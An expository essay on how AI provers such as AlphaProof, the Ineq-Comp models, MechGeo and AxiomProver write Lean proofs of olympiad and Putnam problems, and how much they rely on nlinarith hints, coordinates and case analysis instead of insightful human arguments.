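Some inequalities do not suit the method. The Motzkin polynomial, 1 + x²y⁴ + x⁴y² − 3x²y², is never negative but is not a sum of squares of polynomials, so adding squared hints alone cannot produce it. When Bailey (2025) asked Lean users *Can nlinarith prove the Motzkin polynomial positive?*, one called it "pretty unlikely" and another gave the textbook proof. That proof uses the AM–GM inequality, which states that the average of nonnegative numbers is at least their geometric mean. The geometric mean of 1, x²y⁴ and x⁴y² is the cube root of x⁶y⁶, or x²y², so their sum is at least 3x²y².

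### OpenAI's olympiad proofs of 2022

An early prover already relied on nlinarith for some of its best-known results. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, trained a model with 774 million parameters by expert iteration. It proved two statements adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One, from 1964, says that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

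a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The model's proof was one line, a call to nlinarith with the squares of b − a, c − b, a − c and c − a as hints. The last two squares are equal, so the hints are the same three squares as in the example above.

The following identity shows how the tactic can get from those squares to an olympiad problem. The right-hand side of the inequality minus the left equals

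½[(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²].

In a triangle, each side is shorter than the other two together, so every factor such as b + c − a is positive. Each term in the brackets is therefore a hypothesis multiplied by a hint, which is the kind of product nlinarith forms in its second step. The model supplied three standard squares as hints, and the tactic could find the rest.

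Someone reading only the Lean line would also have no reason to suspect that the triangle condition is unnecessary. The inequality holds for all positive a, b and c, and is a case of Schur's inequality. *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, reports that OpenAI informally traced the hints to Schur.

OpenAI's 2022 announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, presented the ability to invent terms for tactics as emerging from training. One reader objected online that the Lean tactics had done most of the proving and that a combinatorics or number theory problem would have been more impressive. Another replied that even a ten-symbol hint has to be found among an enormous number of possible strings, only a few of which work. Both are right, because finding hints that work can be a hard search problem without requiring much understanding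 of the inequality.

Another of the model's proofs makes the distinction clearer. A problem from the 1990 AIME gives ax + by = 3, ax² + by² = 7, ax³ + by³ = 16 and ax⁴ + by⁴ = 42, and asks for ax⁵ + by⁵. The usual solution calculates each value from the previous two by a fixed rule involving x + y and xy. Solving for these gives x + y = −14 and xy = −38, so the answer is 42·(−14) − 16·(−38) = 20. The Lean statement supplied the answer, and the model proved it with nlinarith. Polu and colleagues found that two of the proof's four hints were essential, the squares of x − y and x + y − 2, neither of which has any obvious connection to the rule.

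The prover's search also favored such calls because it gave priority to goals that looked likely to have short proofs. It measured length in tactic applications, so a call to nlinarith counted as one step however much calculation it set off. A short proof can therefore take a long time to run. In *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1*, betaveros examined a proof by the model whose length Polu and colleagues had compared favorably with that of a human formalization. The problem gives 98 numbers, each 1 more than the one before, that add up to 137, and asks for the sum of every second number, starting with the second. A person can solve it by noticing that each of those 49 numbers is 1 more than its predecessor, so the wanted sum S satisfies S + (S − 49) = 137 and equals 93. The model's proof expanded both sums term by term, rewrote every term using the sequence's starting value, and solved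 the resulting linear equation.

According to the Alignment Forum summary, the prover took a different approach to another inequality, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality several times before ending with an nlinarith call.

### AlphaProof on the 2020 olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a much larger effort, also learned by reinforcement learning from Lean's verdicts. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at an IMO, a silver-medal score, as Nature Asia (2025) reports. The supplement to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, prints several of its proofs. One is for Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO, which takes four positive numbers with a sum of 1, labeled so that a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, and asks for a proof of the inequality

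(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

The proof has two steps. AlphaProof first applies Mathlib's weighted AM–GM inequality for four numbers, using a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as their weights. This gives

aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²,

which gets rid of the variable exponents. It then calls nlinarith with this fact and four hints about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

Each hint is only the identity x³ = x·(x·x), which is true of every number and so adds no information. But each contains the product x·x, and Mathlib's *Linarith preprocessing* page explains that nlinarith adds a nonnegativity fact for any such product in its input. The hints presumably work by getting (a − b)² and the other squares onto the tactic's list. They are an effective way to use the tactic, but a reader learns nothing about the inequality from them.

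The standard human solution opens the same way. AoPS Wiki's *2020 IMO Problems/Problem 2* applies weighted AM–GM and then replaces a + 2b + 3c + 4d with something larger in front of each square, using the order of the variables. For example, it is at most a + 3b + 3c + 3d because d ≤ b. Doing this for all four squares gives

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) ≤ a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d) + b²(3a + b + 3c + 3d) + c²(3a + 3b + c + 3d) + d²(3a + 3b + 3c + d).

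The right-hand side contains every term of (a + b + c + d)³ except those with three different variables, such as 6abc. These missing terms are positive, so the right-hand side is less than (a + b + c + d)³, which is 1.

AlphaProof's version therefore keeps the main idea but does not explain the rest. The human argument shows why the inequality is strict and how much slack it has, while the nlinarith call shows only that some combination of facts proves it. The loss is modest. Mathlib's *IMO 2020 Q2*, a human-written Lean proof of the problem, notes that the inequality left after AM–GM "can be proved in many ways" by expanding and comparing terms, so a mathematician might not care which one the machine found.

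It is less clear whether AlphaProof discovered the main idea itself. The change record *feat(archive/imo): IMO 2020 Q2* shows that the AM–GM lemma it cites was added to Mathlib along with the human proof of this problem. AlphaProof's fine-tuning data included 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib. If those pairs covered the library's archive of olympiad solutions, AlphaProof may have been trained on this step. Either way, someone had already formalized the insight so that a Lean proof could use it in one line.

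### Ineq-Comp

These are individual proofs, and a prover's developers choose which ones to print. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested inequality provers more systematically. They wrote Lean statements and proofs for 75 fairly easy "seed" problems: 25 using AM–GM, 25 using Cauchy–Schwarz, and 25 using other methods such as Jensen's and Schur's inequalities. They then made two variants of each problem.

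A Type I variant duplicates the seed with new variables and multiplies the two copies together, or adds them if multiplying would not be valid. For example, (x + y)(1/x + 1/y) ≥ 4 for positive x and y becomes

(x + y)(1/x + 1/y)(a + b)(1/a + 1/b) ≥ 16.

A Type II variant changes the variables in a simple way, such as replacing each with its square. Anyone who understands the seed should find both kinds easy, but a prover that has only found a combination of squares for the seed has to find a new combination.

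The researchers tested five provers that write whole proofs, two systems that search step by step, and a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with and without written reasoning before the proof. They allowed the whole-proof provers and the general model up to 3,200 attempts per problem. The AM–GM results at that budget were:

| Model | Seed | Type I (duplicated) | Type II (changed variables) |
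|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, no reasoning | 52% | 40% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with reasoning | 60% | 44% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| STP | 64% | 44% | 40% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 80% | 44% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 96% | 84% | 76% |

With 25 problems in each column, one problem is worth 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL and Goedel-Prover-SFT each solved 15 seeds and only one duplicated problem. Kimina solved 80% of the seeds, 44% of the duplicated problems and 64% of those with changed variables. Its drop on duplicated problems was steeper with fewer attempts. At 32 attempts, it averaged 59% on the seeds and 12% on the duplicated problems.

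Step-by-step search didn't help much. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL with tree search reached 8% on duplicated AM–GM problems at its largest budget, and InternLM2.5-StepProver solved none.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is a partial exception. Its developers trained it to divide problems into smaller ones, which is the skill needed to prove a duplicated inequality. On the Cauchy–Schwarz problems, its score still fell from 76% to 52% on duplicated problems and 48% on those with changed variables. On the remaining group, it fell only from 68% to 64% on both.

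Zhao and colleagues also generated 100 harder problems by combining different seeds. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 22 of them in 128 attempts, and the other whole-proof provers each solved fewer than 8. OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language on similar combinations, reliably broke them into parts and mostly failed by making mistakes within a part. The comparison is informal because Lean did not check o3's arguments, but it suggests that the problems' structure was not what made them hard.

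### AM–GM in the comments, nlinarith in the proof

Zhao and colleagues found that the models frequently named a suitable inequality, such as AM–GM or Cauchy–Schwarz, in their comments or reasoning, and sometimes described how to split the problem, but then wrote Lean code that passed squares to nlinarith. Of the models tested, only Kimina correctly applied Mathlib's AM–GM inequality.

One of the general-purpose model's proofs shows what this loses. Part of the problem is to prove, for positive x, y and z with xyz = 1, that

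(4/7)x³y + (1/7)y³z + (2/7)z³x ≥ x.

Weighted AM–GM explains the weights. It shows that the left-hand side is at least (x³y)^(4/7)·(y³z)^(1/7)·(z³x)^(2/7), which simplifies to x²yz, and this equals x because xyz = 1. Whoever wrote the problem must have chosen the weights for this reason. The model's proof has a comment to apply AM–GM, but the next line instead gives nlinarith three squares and three positive products. The proof is valid, but it doesn't explain the choice of weights.

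The contrast is just as clear in the problem with the bound of 16. Before writing its proof, the general-purpose model reasoned that each half is at least 4 and that multiplying the two gives 16. Its Lean proof instead clears the denominators and asks nlinarith to prove (x + y)²(a + b)² ≥ 16xyab in one go. This works because

(x + y)²(a + b)² − 16xyab = (x − y)²(a + b)² + 4xy(a − b)²,

and each term on the right, apart from the factor 4, is a product of two facts that the model had supplied. Kimina proved the same theorem the natural way. It showed that (x + y)(1/x + 1/y) − 4 = (x − y)²/(xy), did the same for a and b, and combined the halves. So a prover trained to satisfy Lean can still write a proof that follows the structure of the problem.

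Treating a duplicated problem as a whole soon becomes expensive. In another proof, the general-purpose model faced

(a³ + b³ + c³)(x³ + y³ + z³) ≥ (a²b + b²c + c²a)(x²y + y²z + z²x)

for positive numbers. One could prove the inequality for a, b and c, observe that x, y and z work the same way, and multiply. The model handed the whole thing to nlinarith with 15 squares as hints. Together with the hypotheses, nine positive products and the negated goal, that makes 31 facts and 496 pairs to multiply. This attempt succeeded, but the tactic multiplies facts only in pairs, so a proof that needs a product of three or four of them may be out of its reach unless the model supplies some of the multiplication. This probably accounts for some of the drops on duplicated problems, though Zhao and colleagues did not separate failures of this kind from others.

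The evidence about style is limited. Zhao and colleagues describe a pattern and print examples, but they do not count how many proofs used each method. Squares can also be the right tool. The AM–GM inequality for two numbers follows from (√x − √y)² ≥ 0, and five of the seeds were deliberately sum-of-squares problems.

### Two attempts to help the models

If the models lacked only a proof of the seed, giving them one should solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues put the complete, checked Lean proof of each seed in the prompt and asked for a proof of its variants. They conclude that the models still struggled. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with reasoning, at 128 attempts, are more mixed than that:

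| Problems | Without the seed's proof | With the seed's proof |
|---|---|---|
| AM–GM, duplicated | 19% | 16% |
| AM–GM, changed variables | 26% | 44% |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, duplicated | 33% | 84% |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, changed variables | 22% | 40% |
| Other, duplicated | 28% | 56% |
| Other, changed variables | 29% | 60% |

Giving models the seed problem's proof improved results in five groups out of six, and it helped a great deal on duplicated Cauchy–Schwarz problems. Much of the difficulty there apparently lay in writing the Lean proof of one half, rather than in seeing that the problem had two halves. Results on duplicated AM–GM problems did not improve. The test used only general-purpose models, so it doesn't show whether a specialized prover such as Kimina could use a proof it was given.

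The researchers also generated thousands of combined and transformed problems from the 25 AM–GM seeds to use for training. They gave another model the seed proofs, had it prove as many of the new problems as it could, and kept the proofs that Lean accepted. They then fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-SFT on these proofs, mixed with 5,000 of its original training examples to prevent a general decline in its performance.

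At 3,200 attempts, the prover's score on duplicated AM–GM problems rose from 4% to 64%. Its score on AM–GM problems with changed variables rose only from 24% to 28%, and neither kind of Cauchy–Schwarz variant improved. In the remaining group, its score fell from 24% to 20% on duplicated problems and from 36% to 20% on those with changed variables. The prover had learned to take apart products of inequalities it had trained on, but not products in general. Its score on miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems in Lean, stayed the same, so testing on that benchmark alone would not have revealed the gain or the losses.

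### Reward, training data or library?

If the selection argument is right, a proof-checked reward will reinforce nlinarith wherever it succeeds more often than citing a named inequality. The reliance on nlinarith is consistent with this, but training data and the design of Mathlib could also explain it.

The library is probably the underlying cause. When Kimina applied AM–GM, the goal was (2/5)x + (2/5)y + (1/5)z ≥ x^(2/5)·y^(2/5)·z^(1/5), which already has the form of Mathlib's lemma. Kimina still had to prove seven side conditions: that the three numbers and three weights are nonnegative, and that the weights add up to 1. In the problem with the sevenths, it would also have had to show in Lean that the product of three fractional powers simplifies to x²yz. A person does this in their head, but in Lean each step can fail. A call to nlinarith avoids fractional powers.

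AlphaProof's olympiad proof fits the same explanation. Its variables appear as exponents, so nlinarith could not have expanded the expression, and the lemma matched it directly. In both examples, the prover used AM–GM where brute force was unavailable and the insightful step was easy to formalize. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they are what one would expect if the choice depended on how hard each argument is to formalize.

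Training data must also matter. People who write Lean routinely give nlinarith hints, and Imperial College London's *nlinarith*, a teaching note for students, describes how. A model could learn the habit by imitation. The general-purpose model in Ineq-Comp relied on nlinarith much as the specialized provers did, which suggests that the habit can arise without a prover's reinforcement learning.

Imitation of human proofs only partly explains the prover's use of nlinarith. Polu and colleagues observed that their model called nlinarith once where human formalizers would usually break the problem up. By the ninth round of expert iteration, more than 90% of the model's training data came from its own accepted proofs. Training on these proofs could have reinforced the habit, but the search's preference for short proofs would also have favored it, and the researchers didn't report how often nlinarith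 appeared in each round.

Ineq-Comp can't show how much the reward adds, because it did not compare any prover with its version before reinforcement learning. For instance, it tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL but not the supervised model that came before it. Its results are also becoming dated, since all of its provers are from 2025 or earlier and the two strongest have only 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had already closed much of the gap on duplicated AM–GM problems without applying AM–GM, so one would have to read a newer prover's proofs, not just compare scores, to tell whether it had stopped relying on nlinarith.

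## Geometry proved with coordinates

A classical geometry proof uses properties of a figure, such as congruent triangles and equal angles. One can often prove the same theorem by giving every point coordinates and calculating. In Lean, the calculation tends to be easier, partly because algebra tactics can finish it and partly because the classical argument relies on facts that people read off the diagram without noticing.

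### Thales' theorem both ways

Thales' theorem states that if AB is a diameter of a circle and C is any other point on the circle, then angle ACB is a right angle.

For the classical proof, let O be the center. OA, OB and OC are all radii, so triangles OAC and OBC are isosceles. Call the two equal angles of the first triangle α and those of the second β. Triangle ABC then has angles α at A, β at B and α + β at C. These add up to 180°, so α + β = 90°.

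For the coordinate proof, put O at (0, 0), A at (−r, 0), B at (r, 0) and C at (x, y), with x² + y² = r². Two vectors are perpendicular when their dot product is 0. For the vectors from C to A and from C to B, the dot product is

(−r − x)(r − x) + (−y)(−y) = x² + y² − r² = 0.

In Lean, the algebra takes one tactic:

```lean
example (x y r : ℝ) (h : x^2 + y^2 = r^2) :
    (-r - x) * (r - x) + (-y) * (-y) = 0 := by
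  linear_combination h
```

Here linear_combination checks that the goal is a combination of known equations, in this case h taken once.

The proof with isosceles triangles explains the 90° as half of the 180° in a triangle. With small changes, the same argument works for a chord that isn't a diameter, and gives the inscribed angle theorem. But the calculation also covers points that aren't on the circle. The dot product equals x² + y² − r² wherever C is, so the angle is obtuse when C is inside the circle, where the dot product is negative, and acute when C is outside, where it is positive. The classical proof doesn't show this without more work.

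### Facts read off the diagram

The classical proof skips several steps. Angle OAC equals angle BAC only because O lies between A and B, and the angle at C is α + β only because the line CO runs between CA and CB. The two small triangles also need C to be different from A and B. A student wouldn't lose marks for leaving these facts out in an exam, but Lean requires a proof of each one.

*Euclean* (2026) gives an example from a Harvard–MIT competition problem in which a point P lies on side BC of a triangle. A reader can see from the figure that angles APB and APC add up to 180°, so their cosines sum to zero. The Lean proof must first use the fact that P is on the segment to obtain a negative number k with B − P = k(C − P).

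An angle relation can also hold in one figure and fail in another. By the inscribed angle theorem, a chord's angle at the center is twice its angle at the circumference. If angles run from 0° to 180°, this fails when the angle at the circumference is obtuse. For example, when that angle is 100°, the angle at the center is 160°, not 200°. Oriented angles, which have a sign and wrap around after a full turn, avoid the problem. *Unoriented version of the circumcircle angle theorem* (Tan, 2025) pointed out that Mathlib had the oriented version but not the ordinary one, so anyone working with ordinary angles had to convert between the two first.

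Even the formal statement of a geometry problem needs conditions that the original leaves to the diagram. In Joseph Myers's Lean version of Problem 2 from the 2025 IMO, the hypotheses specify the order of four points on a line, that A, C and D are not collinear, and that two intersection points differ from A. The conclusion also requires showing that B, E and F are not collinear, and so determine a circle, before proving that a line touches that circle.

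These conditions are easy to miss. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had three experts check 200 geometry statements that a language model had translated into Lean. The experts accepted 157 as faithful, but the researchers' prover then refuted 22 of those with counterexamples. One translated IMO problem defined a parallelogram as any four points whose opposite sides were parallel. This definition allowed all four points to lie on one line, and the two angles that should have been equal came out as 180° and 0°.

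### Algebraic methods and geometry engines

Coordinates turn a typical geometry theorem into a question about polynomials. The hypotheses become equations p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0 and the conclusion becomes q = 0. If one can find polynomials c₁, …, cₙ such that

q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ,

then q must be 0 whenever the hypotheses hold. In the proof of Thales' theorem there is one hypothesis and its multiplier is 1.

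Two classic methods make the search systematic. A Gröbner basis is an equivalent set of equations, chosen so that dividing q by them leaves remainder 0 exactly when suitable multipliers exist. Wu's method arranges the equations roughly in the order one would construct the figure. It then divides q by one equation at a time, removing the most recently introduced variable at each step. If the final remainder is 0, the theorem holds as long as certain coefficients are not 0. The exceptions are often degenerate figures, so the method can find conditions the original statement left out.

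A computer algebra program can do this search outside Lean. Lean then only has to multiply out the result and compare terms. The multipliers prove the theorem but rarely give a reader any idea why it is true.

Geometry engines look for classical proofs instead of using coordinates. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a program that applies geometric rules with a language model that suggests auxiliary points, the extra points that many olympiad proofs depend on. It produces a list of steps about equal angles, similar triangles and points on a circle. A person can follow these steps on a figure, even if the list is long and includes a construction with no obvious motivation.

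Such engines are fast and strong. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover Announcement* reports that its geometry system proved Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO in 2 seconds, while the company's Lean prover needed three days for each of two number theory problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2026) describes a system that uses heuristics to choose auxiliary points and solves 28 of the 30 problems in a standard IMO set, more than AlphaGeometry.

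Geometry engines use specialized languages that can't express every problem. *Newclid* (2024), which presents a replacement for AlphaGeometry, notes that the original had no concept of segment length and so couldn't use the Pythagorean theorem. AlphaGeometry2 has a richer language, but Shen and colleagues note that it still can't express 12% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. These engines also work outside Lean. For the problems ByteDance solved in 2025, its announcement links to a PDF for the geometry problem and to Lean files for the others.

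### An IMO problem from 2026

Shen and colleagues combine the two approaches inside Lean. In their system, a language model plans a proof in geometric terms, converts selected parts into polynomials, and can call a computer algebra program to find multipliers. Lean checks the result. They print one of its proofs in full, for Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO.

In this problem, M and N are the midpoints of sides AB and AC of triangle ABC. Points K and L inside the triangle satisfy three angle equations, one of which is ∠KBA = ∠ACL. The task is to prove that OM = ON, where O is the center of the circle through A, K and L. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives the original wording.

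The Lean proof is 569 lines long. It uses coordinates with A at the origin and B on the horizontal axis, so that B = (b, 0), C = (u, v), K = (x, y) and L = (p, q), and it has four main stages:

1. It uses the positions of K and L to show that the angles in each equation open in the same direction, or at least not in opposite ones.
2. It turns each equation between angles into a polynomial equation, using dot products and their counterpart for signed area, the cross product.
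3. It combines the three equations, with explicit multipliers, into a single polynomial equation F = 0.
4. It uses F = 0 and the equations for O to prove that OM² = ON².

In the third stage, one of the multipliers has 22 terms, and nothing in the file connects them with a feature of the triangle. The combination gives v·((x − b)² + y²)·F = 0, and the proof then gets F = 0 by cancelling the first two factors, which are not 0 because C is not on the line AB and K is not B. Conditions that people read off a diagram become factors that must not be 0.

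A proof with coordinates still has to establish where points lie in the diagram. The first stage and its supporting lemmas take up about a third of the file, because showing that a point is inside a triangle requires inequalities, which the polynomial equations can't express.

In other cases the system's plan contains a good deal of geometry. Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO takes a triangle ABC with orthocenter H, the point where its altitudes meet. For each side, it draws the circle through H centered at that side's midpoint, and it asks for a proof that the six points where these circles meet their sides lie on one circle. Converting everything to coordinates at once would give 16 equations in 22 variables. The system instead looked at the distance from each point to the circumcenter O, the center of the circle through A, B and C. If A₁ is one of the points on BC and M is the midpoint of BC,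 then OM is perpendicular to BC, so by the Pythagorean theorem

OA₁² = OM² + MA₁² = OM² + HM².

The same holds for the other five points, and algebra then shows that the sum on the right is the same for all three sides. Each calculation needs at most ten variables.

A person might replace the last calculation with an argument about the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of all three sides. Its center P is the midpoint of OH, so PM is the same for each side. By the formula for the length of a median, OM² + HM² = 2PM² + OH²/2, so this sum is also the same for each side. The algebra proves the equality without using this circle, but a teacher could put the rest of the proof on a blackboard.

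### How much the algebra helps

Shen and colleagues also measured how much their prover depends on algebra. They ran it on 231 Lean geometry statements with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a limit of two hours per statement:

| Version of the prover | Statements proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73 |
| Without external computer algebra | 29 |
| Also without the tools that convert geometry to polynomials | 19 |

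This is fairly direct evidence that arguments for the same theorems can differ greatly in how hard they are to formalize, which is the first premise of the selection argument. If a model were trained on proofs from the full system, algebra would probably appear in most of them. However, the table doesn't give acceptance rates for two separate styles, because the full system can mix geometry with algebra and even the most restricted version could write out coordinates by hand. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show a change in the kind of proofs a model tends to write.

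With a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, the prover did much better. Of the 43 pre-2026 IMO problems that the researchers translated into Lean, it proved 29 as translated and refuted the other 14. After experts added the missing conditions to those 14, it proved them all. On a separate set of 14 olympiad geometry statements, it proved 12 and refuted the other 2, while the best earlier system had proved 2.

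Other recent Lean proofs vary in how they handle geometry:

| System | Problem | Method |
|---|---|---|
| MechGeo | 2026 IMO, Problem 2 | Coordinates |
| Aristotle | A tutorial example | Coordinates |
| Euclean | Harvard–MIT competition problem | Distances and cosines, then algebra |
| DreamProver | 1988 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Problem 4 | Geometric lemmas |

Two of these four examples use coordinates, and a third reduces the problem to algebra in another way. They are published examples, not a random sample, and the answer to the Harvard–MIT problem is a length, which most people would also calculate. The second example comes from *Part 7. Aristotle prover*, a tutorial on Harmonic's general Lean prover. The tutorial contrasts Aristotle's coordinates with the geometric narrative that Newclid produces.

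The proof in *DreamProver* (2026) is the exception because of the system's library of lemmas. The problem concerns the circumcenters of the triangles IAB, IBC and ICA, where I is the incenter of triangle ABC (the center of the circle that touches all three sides). The system already had a lemma that each of these circumcenters lies on the circle through A, B and C. After citing it, the system only needed the fact that points on a circle are equally far from its center. A person or a system still had to prove the lemma, but after that the geometric argument took little work. As with the prime number theorem, a better library can make the more illuminating proof the easier one to formalize.

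### AxiomProver and the two-colored plane

In Problem B1 of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, every point of the plane is colored red or green. The coloring is such that whenever three points not on a line have the same color, the center of the circle through them has that color too. Contestants must prove that the whole plane is one color.

AxiomProver, a system made by the company Axiom Math, proved this in Lean while attempting the whole exam. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the proof took four and a half hours and has 1,386 lines and 49 theorems. The company's staff had not expected AxiomProver to succeed, because it has no geometry engine.

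People disagree about what kind of proof it is. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) calls it "genuinely geometric in flavor" and reports that the company's mathematicians had to sketch the configuration to follow it. In the Lean forum thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Gavin Zhao (2026) guessed that the system had instead used analytic geometry, which means working with coordinates.

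A short proof of the theorem shows how both could be right. Suppose a red point R and a green point G are a distance d apart. Any circle centered at R has at most two green points on it, because three would make R green. The two circles around R with radii d and 2d therefore have at most four green points in total. Any circle around G with a radius between d and 2d crosses each of them twice. At least one such circle misses all those green points, so it crosses the two circles at four red points. Any three of these would make G red, which is a contradiction.

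This argument is geometric and uses no calculation, but it assumes that the circles cross. Without a suitable lemma, the natural way to prove that in Lean would be to put R at (0, 0) and G at (d, 0) and solve two equations. The overall proof would still be about circles and colors, but the lemmas supporting it would be algebraic.

AxiomProver's proof contains a lemma of this type. According to Axiom, the lemma shows that two circles meet in exactly two points if each passes through the other's center. In coordinates, the equations x² + y² = d² and (x − d)² + y² = d² give x = d/2 and y = ±(√3/2)d. The sketch by Axiom's mathematicians has three circles and seven labeled points, so the overall plan seems geometric. That plan resembles the mathematicians' own solution, which starts from an equilateral triangle whose corners are not all the same color.

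Axiom's label therefore fits the plan. Zhao's guess may still fit the proofs of individual lemmas. The company's summary on social media, that "Geometry is turned to symbols", is compatible with both the label and the guess. None of these descriptions shows how much of the proof relies on coordinates.

MathTensor, another system, proved the same theorem in 439 lines with 16 lemmas. The difference in length could come from a better idea, stronger tactics or a more compact way of writing Lean, so length doesn't settle the question either. AxiomProver's choices also can't be traced to its reward, because Axiom released the proofs before its technical report on the system.

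In Gavin Zhao's thread, Myers suggested that, with enough resources, one could run several AI systems many times on each problem, count how often they found each approach, and compare the results with the range of solutions that human contestants found. This would be a better test than arguing about one proof, because the selection argument is about the distribution of approaches.

He also argued that proving geometry problems without a geometry engine is a useful test of general methods. Much of mathematics has little support in Mathlib, and nobody is going to build a custom engine for every part of it. A prover that can handle geometry without one may also be able to handle those other areas, although Myers cautioned that Euclidean geometry is much closer to Mathlib's core than most advanced mathematics. General systems have since done well on this test. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues,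 2026) reports that a system with no component built for geometry solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, including the one about K and L.

But a general prover can pass Myers's test by converting every figure to polynomials. Algebra tactics work on any problem expressed in coordinates, while a classical proof needs lemmas about circles and angles that the library may lack. Success without an engine is therefore good evidence that a prover can work around missing lemmas, but weaker evidence that it can find the geometric idea.

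### Contestants use coordinates too

One reply is that people also use coordinates under exam pressure. A contestant who can't find the right auxiliary point after an hour may well set up coordinates and calculate. If the algebra is complete and correct, it earns the same marks as a classical proof, so the contestant faces much the same incentive as a prover whose reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof. Choosing coordinates doesn't show that a contestant or a model lacks geometric insight.

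A contestant can read the official solution after the exam and learn the idea they missed, but a prover in basic expert iteration learns only from its own accepted proofs. If those all use coordinates, its training data contains no other approach.

Doing a long expansion by hand also takes time and invites mistakes, so contestants have a reason to keep looking for a better idea. A prover with access to computer algebra has much less need for one, because it can find a 22-term multiplier automatically and Lean can check it.

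## Case checking in the Lean proofs of the 2025 Putnam exam

The proof about the two-colored plane is one of twelve that AxiomProver wrote for the 2025 Putnam. According to Axiom Math, the system solved eight of the twelve problems during the exam on December 6 and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) in the following days. The best human contestant scored 110 out of 120 and the median was 2, according to *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026), a paper on a Google system that also solved all twelve. Axiom compared several of AxiomProver's proofs with its own mathematicians' solutions. It called one proof a victory of brute force and another "raw case analysis".

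The twelve proofs run from 340 to 2,054 lines of Lean, but their length alone doesn't make them brute force. A Lean proof can be long because it works through many cases, which would take a lot of space in any language, or because a short, insightful idea needs hundreds of lines once the details that mathematicians skip are included. Retelling the proof in ordinary language usually shows which it is. An insightful idea fits in a paragraph that convinces any reader who follows it. A case analysis can also be summarized briefly, but the summary gives no reason to believe the result until someone has checked the cases.

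A single call to a tactic can't solve these problems by brute force, as it often could with inequalities. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, gave the same exam to Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, in Rocq, another proof assistant. Rocq's standard automatic tactics alone proved 22% of the miniF2F problems but none of the Putnam problems.

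### A short idea in 2,054 lines

In A5, contestants must find, for each n, the patterns of ups and downs that fit the most permutations of 1, 2, …, n. The permutation 1, 3, 2, for example, goes up and then down. The answer is the two alternating patterns, up-down-up-… and down-up-down-…. For n = 3, up-down and down-up each fit two permutations, while up-up and down-down each fit one.

AxiomProver and Axiom's mathematicians found the same idea, which is to cut the permutation at its largest or smallest number. Suppose that number is in position k. Removing it leaves k − 1 numbers on the left and n − k on the right, and the two sides no longer constrain each other. There are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose which numbers go on the left. Write f(s) for the number of permutations with pattern s. Each permutation has one largest and one smallest number, so adding up the possibilities for both counts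 it twice:

2f(s) is the sum, over all possible positions k, of C(n − 1, k − 1) · f(left part of s) · f(right part of s).

The two ends are always possible positions, but a position between them is possible only if the pattern changes direction there, because the largest number must have an up before it and a down after it, and the smallest must have the reverse. For n = 3, up-down gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so f = 2. Up-up has no middle term, so the sum is 2 and f = 1. An alternating pattern changes direction at every position between the ends, so it has every term. Its left and right parts also alternate, so by induction their counts are as large as possible too.

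AxiomProver's version is the longest of the twelve, at 2,054 lines, and took the most time, 518 minutes. Axiom attributes this to corner cases and bookkeeping, and says someone could prune the file. The k − 1 numbers to the left of the cut, for instance, are usually not 1, …, k − 1. A formal proof has to renumber them in order and show that the pattern stays the same, but such details don't change the idea of the proof.

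Other systems also struggled with A5. ByteDance's prover, trained by reinforcement learning, solved every one of the twelve problems except A5, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of Lean tools, and their system needed 34 hours and 3,263 lines for A5. Baudart and colleagues' agent wrote 2,294 lines of Rocq without finishing. The theorem itself apparently takes a lot of work to formalize, so the length of AxiomProver's proof is weak evidence about its style.

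### Two more ideas that fit in a paragraph

A4 asks for the smallest k such that 2025 real k-by-k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its two neighbors and with none of the others. (Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA.) The answer is 3. AxiomProver had a better idea here than the company's mathematicians, who had ruled out k = 2 and found separate constructions for up to ten matrices, but no general one.

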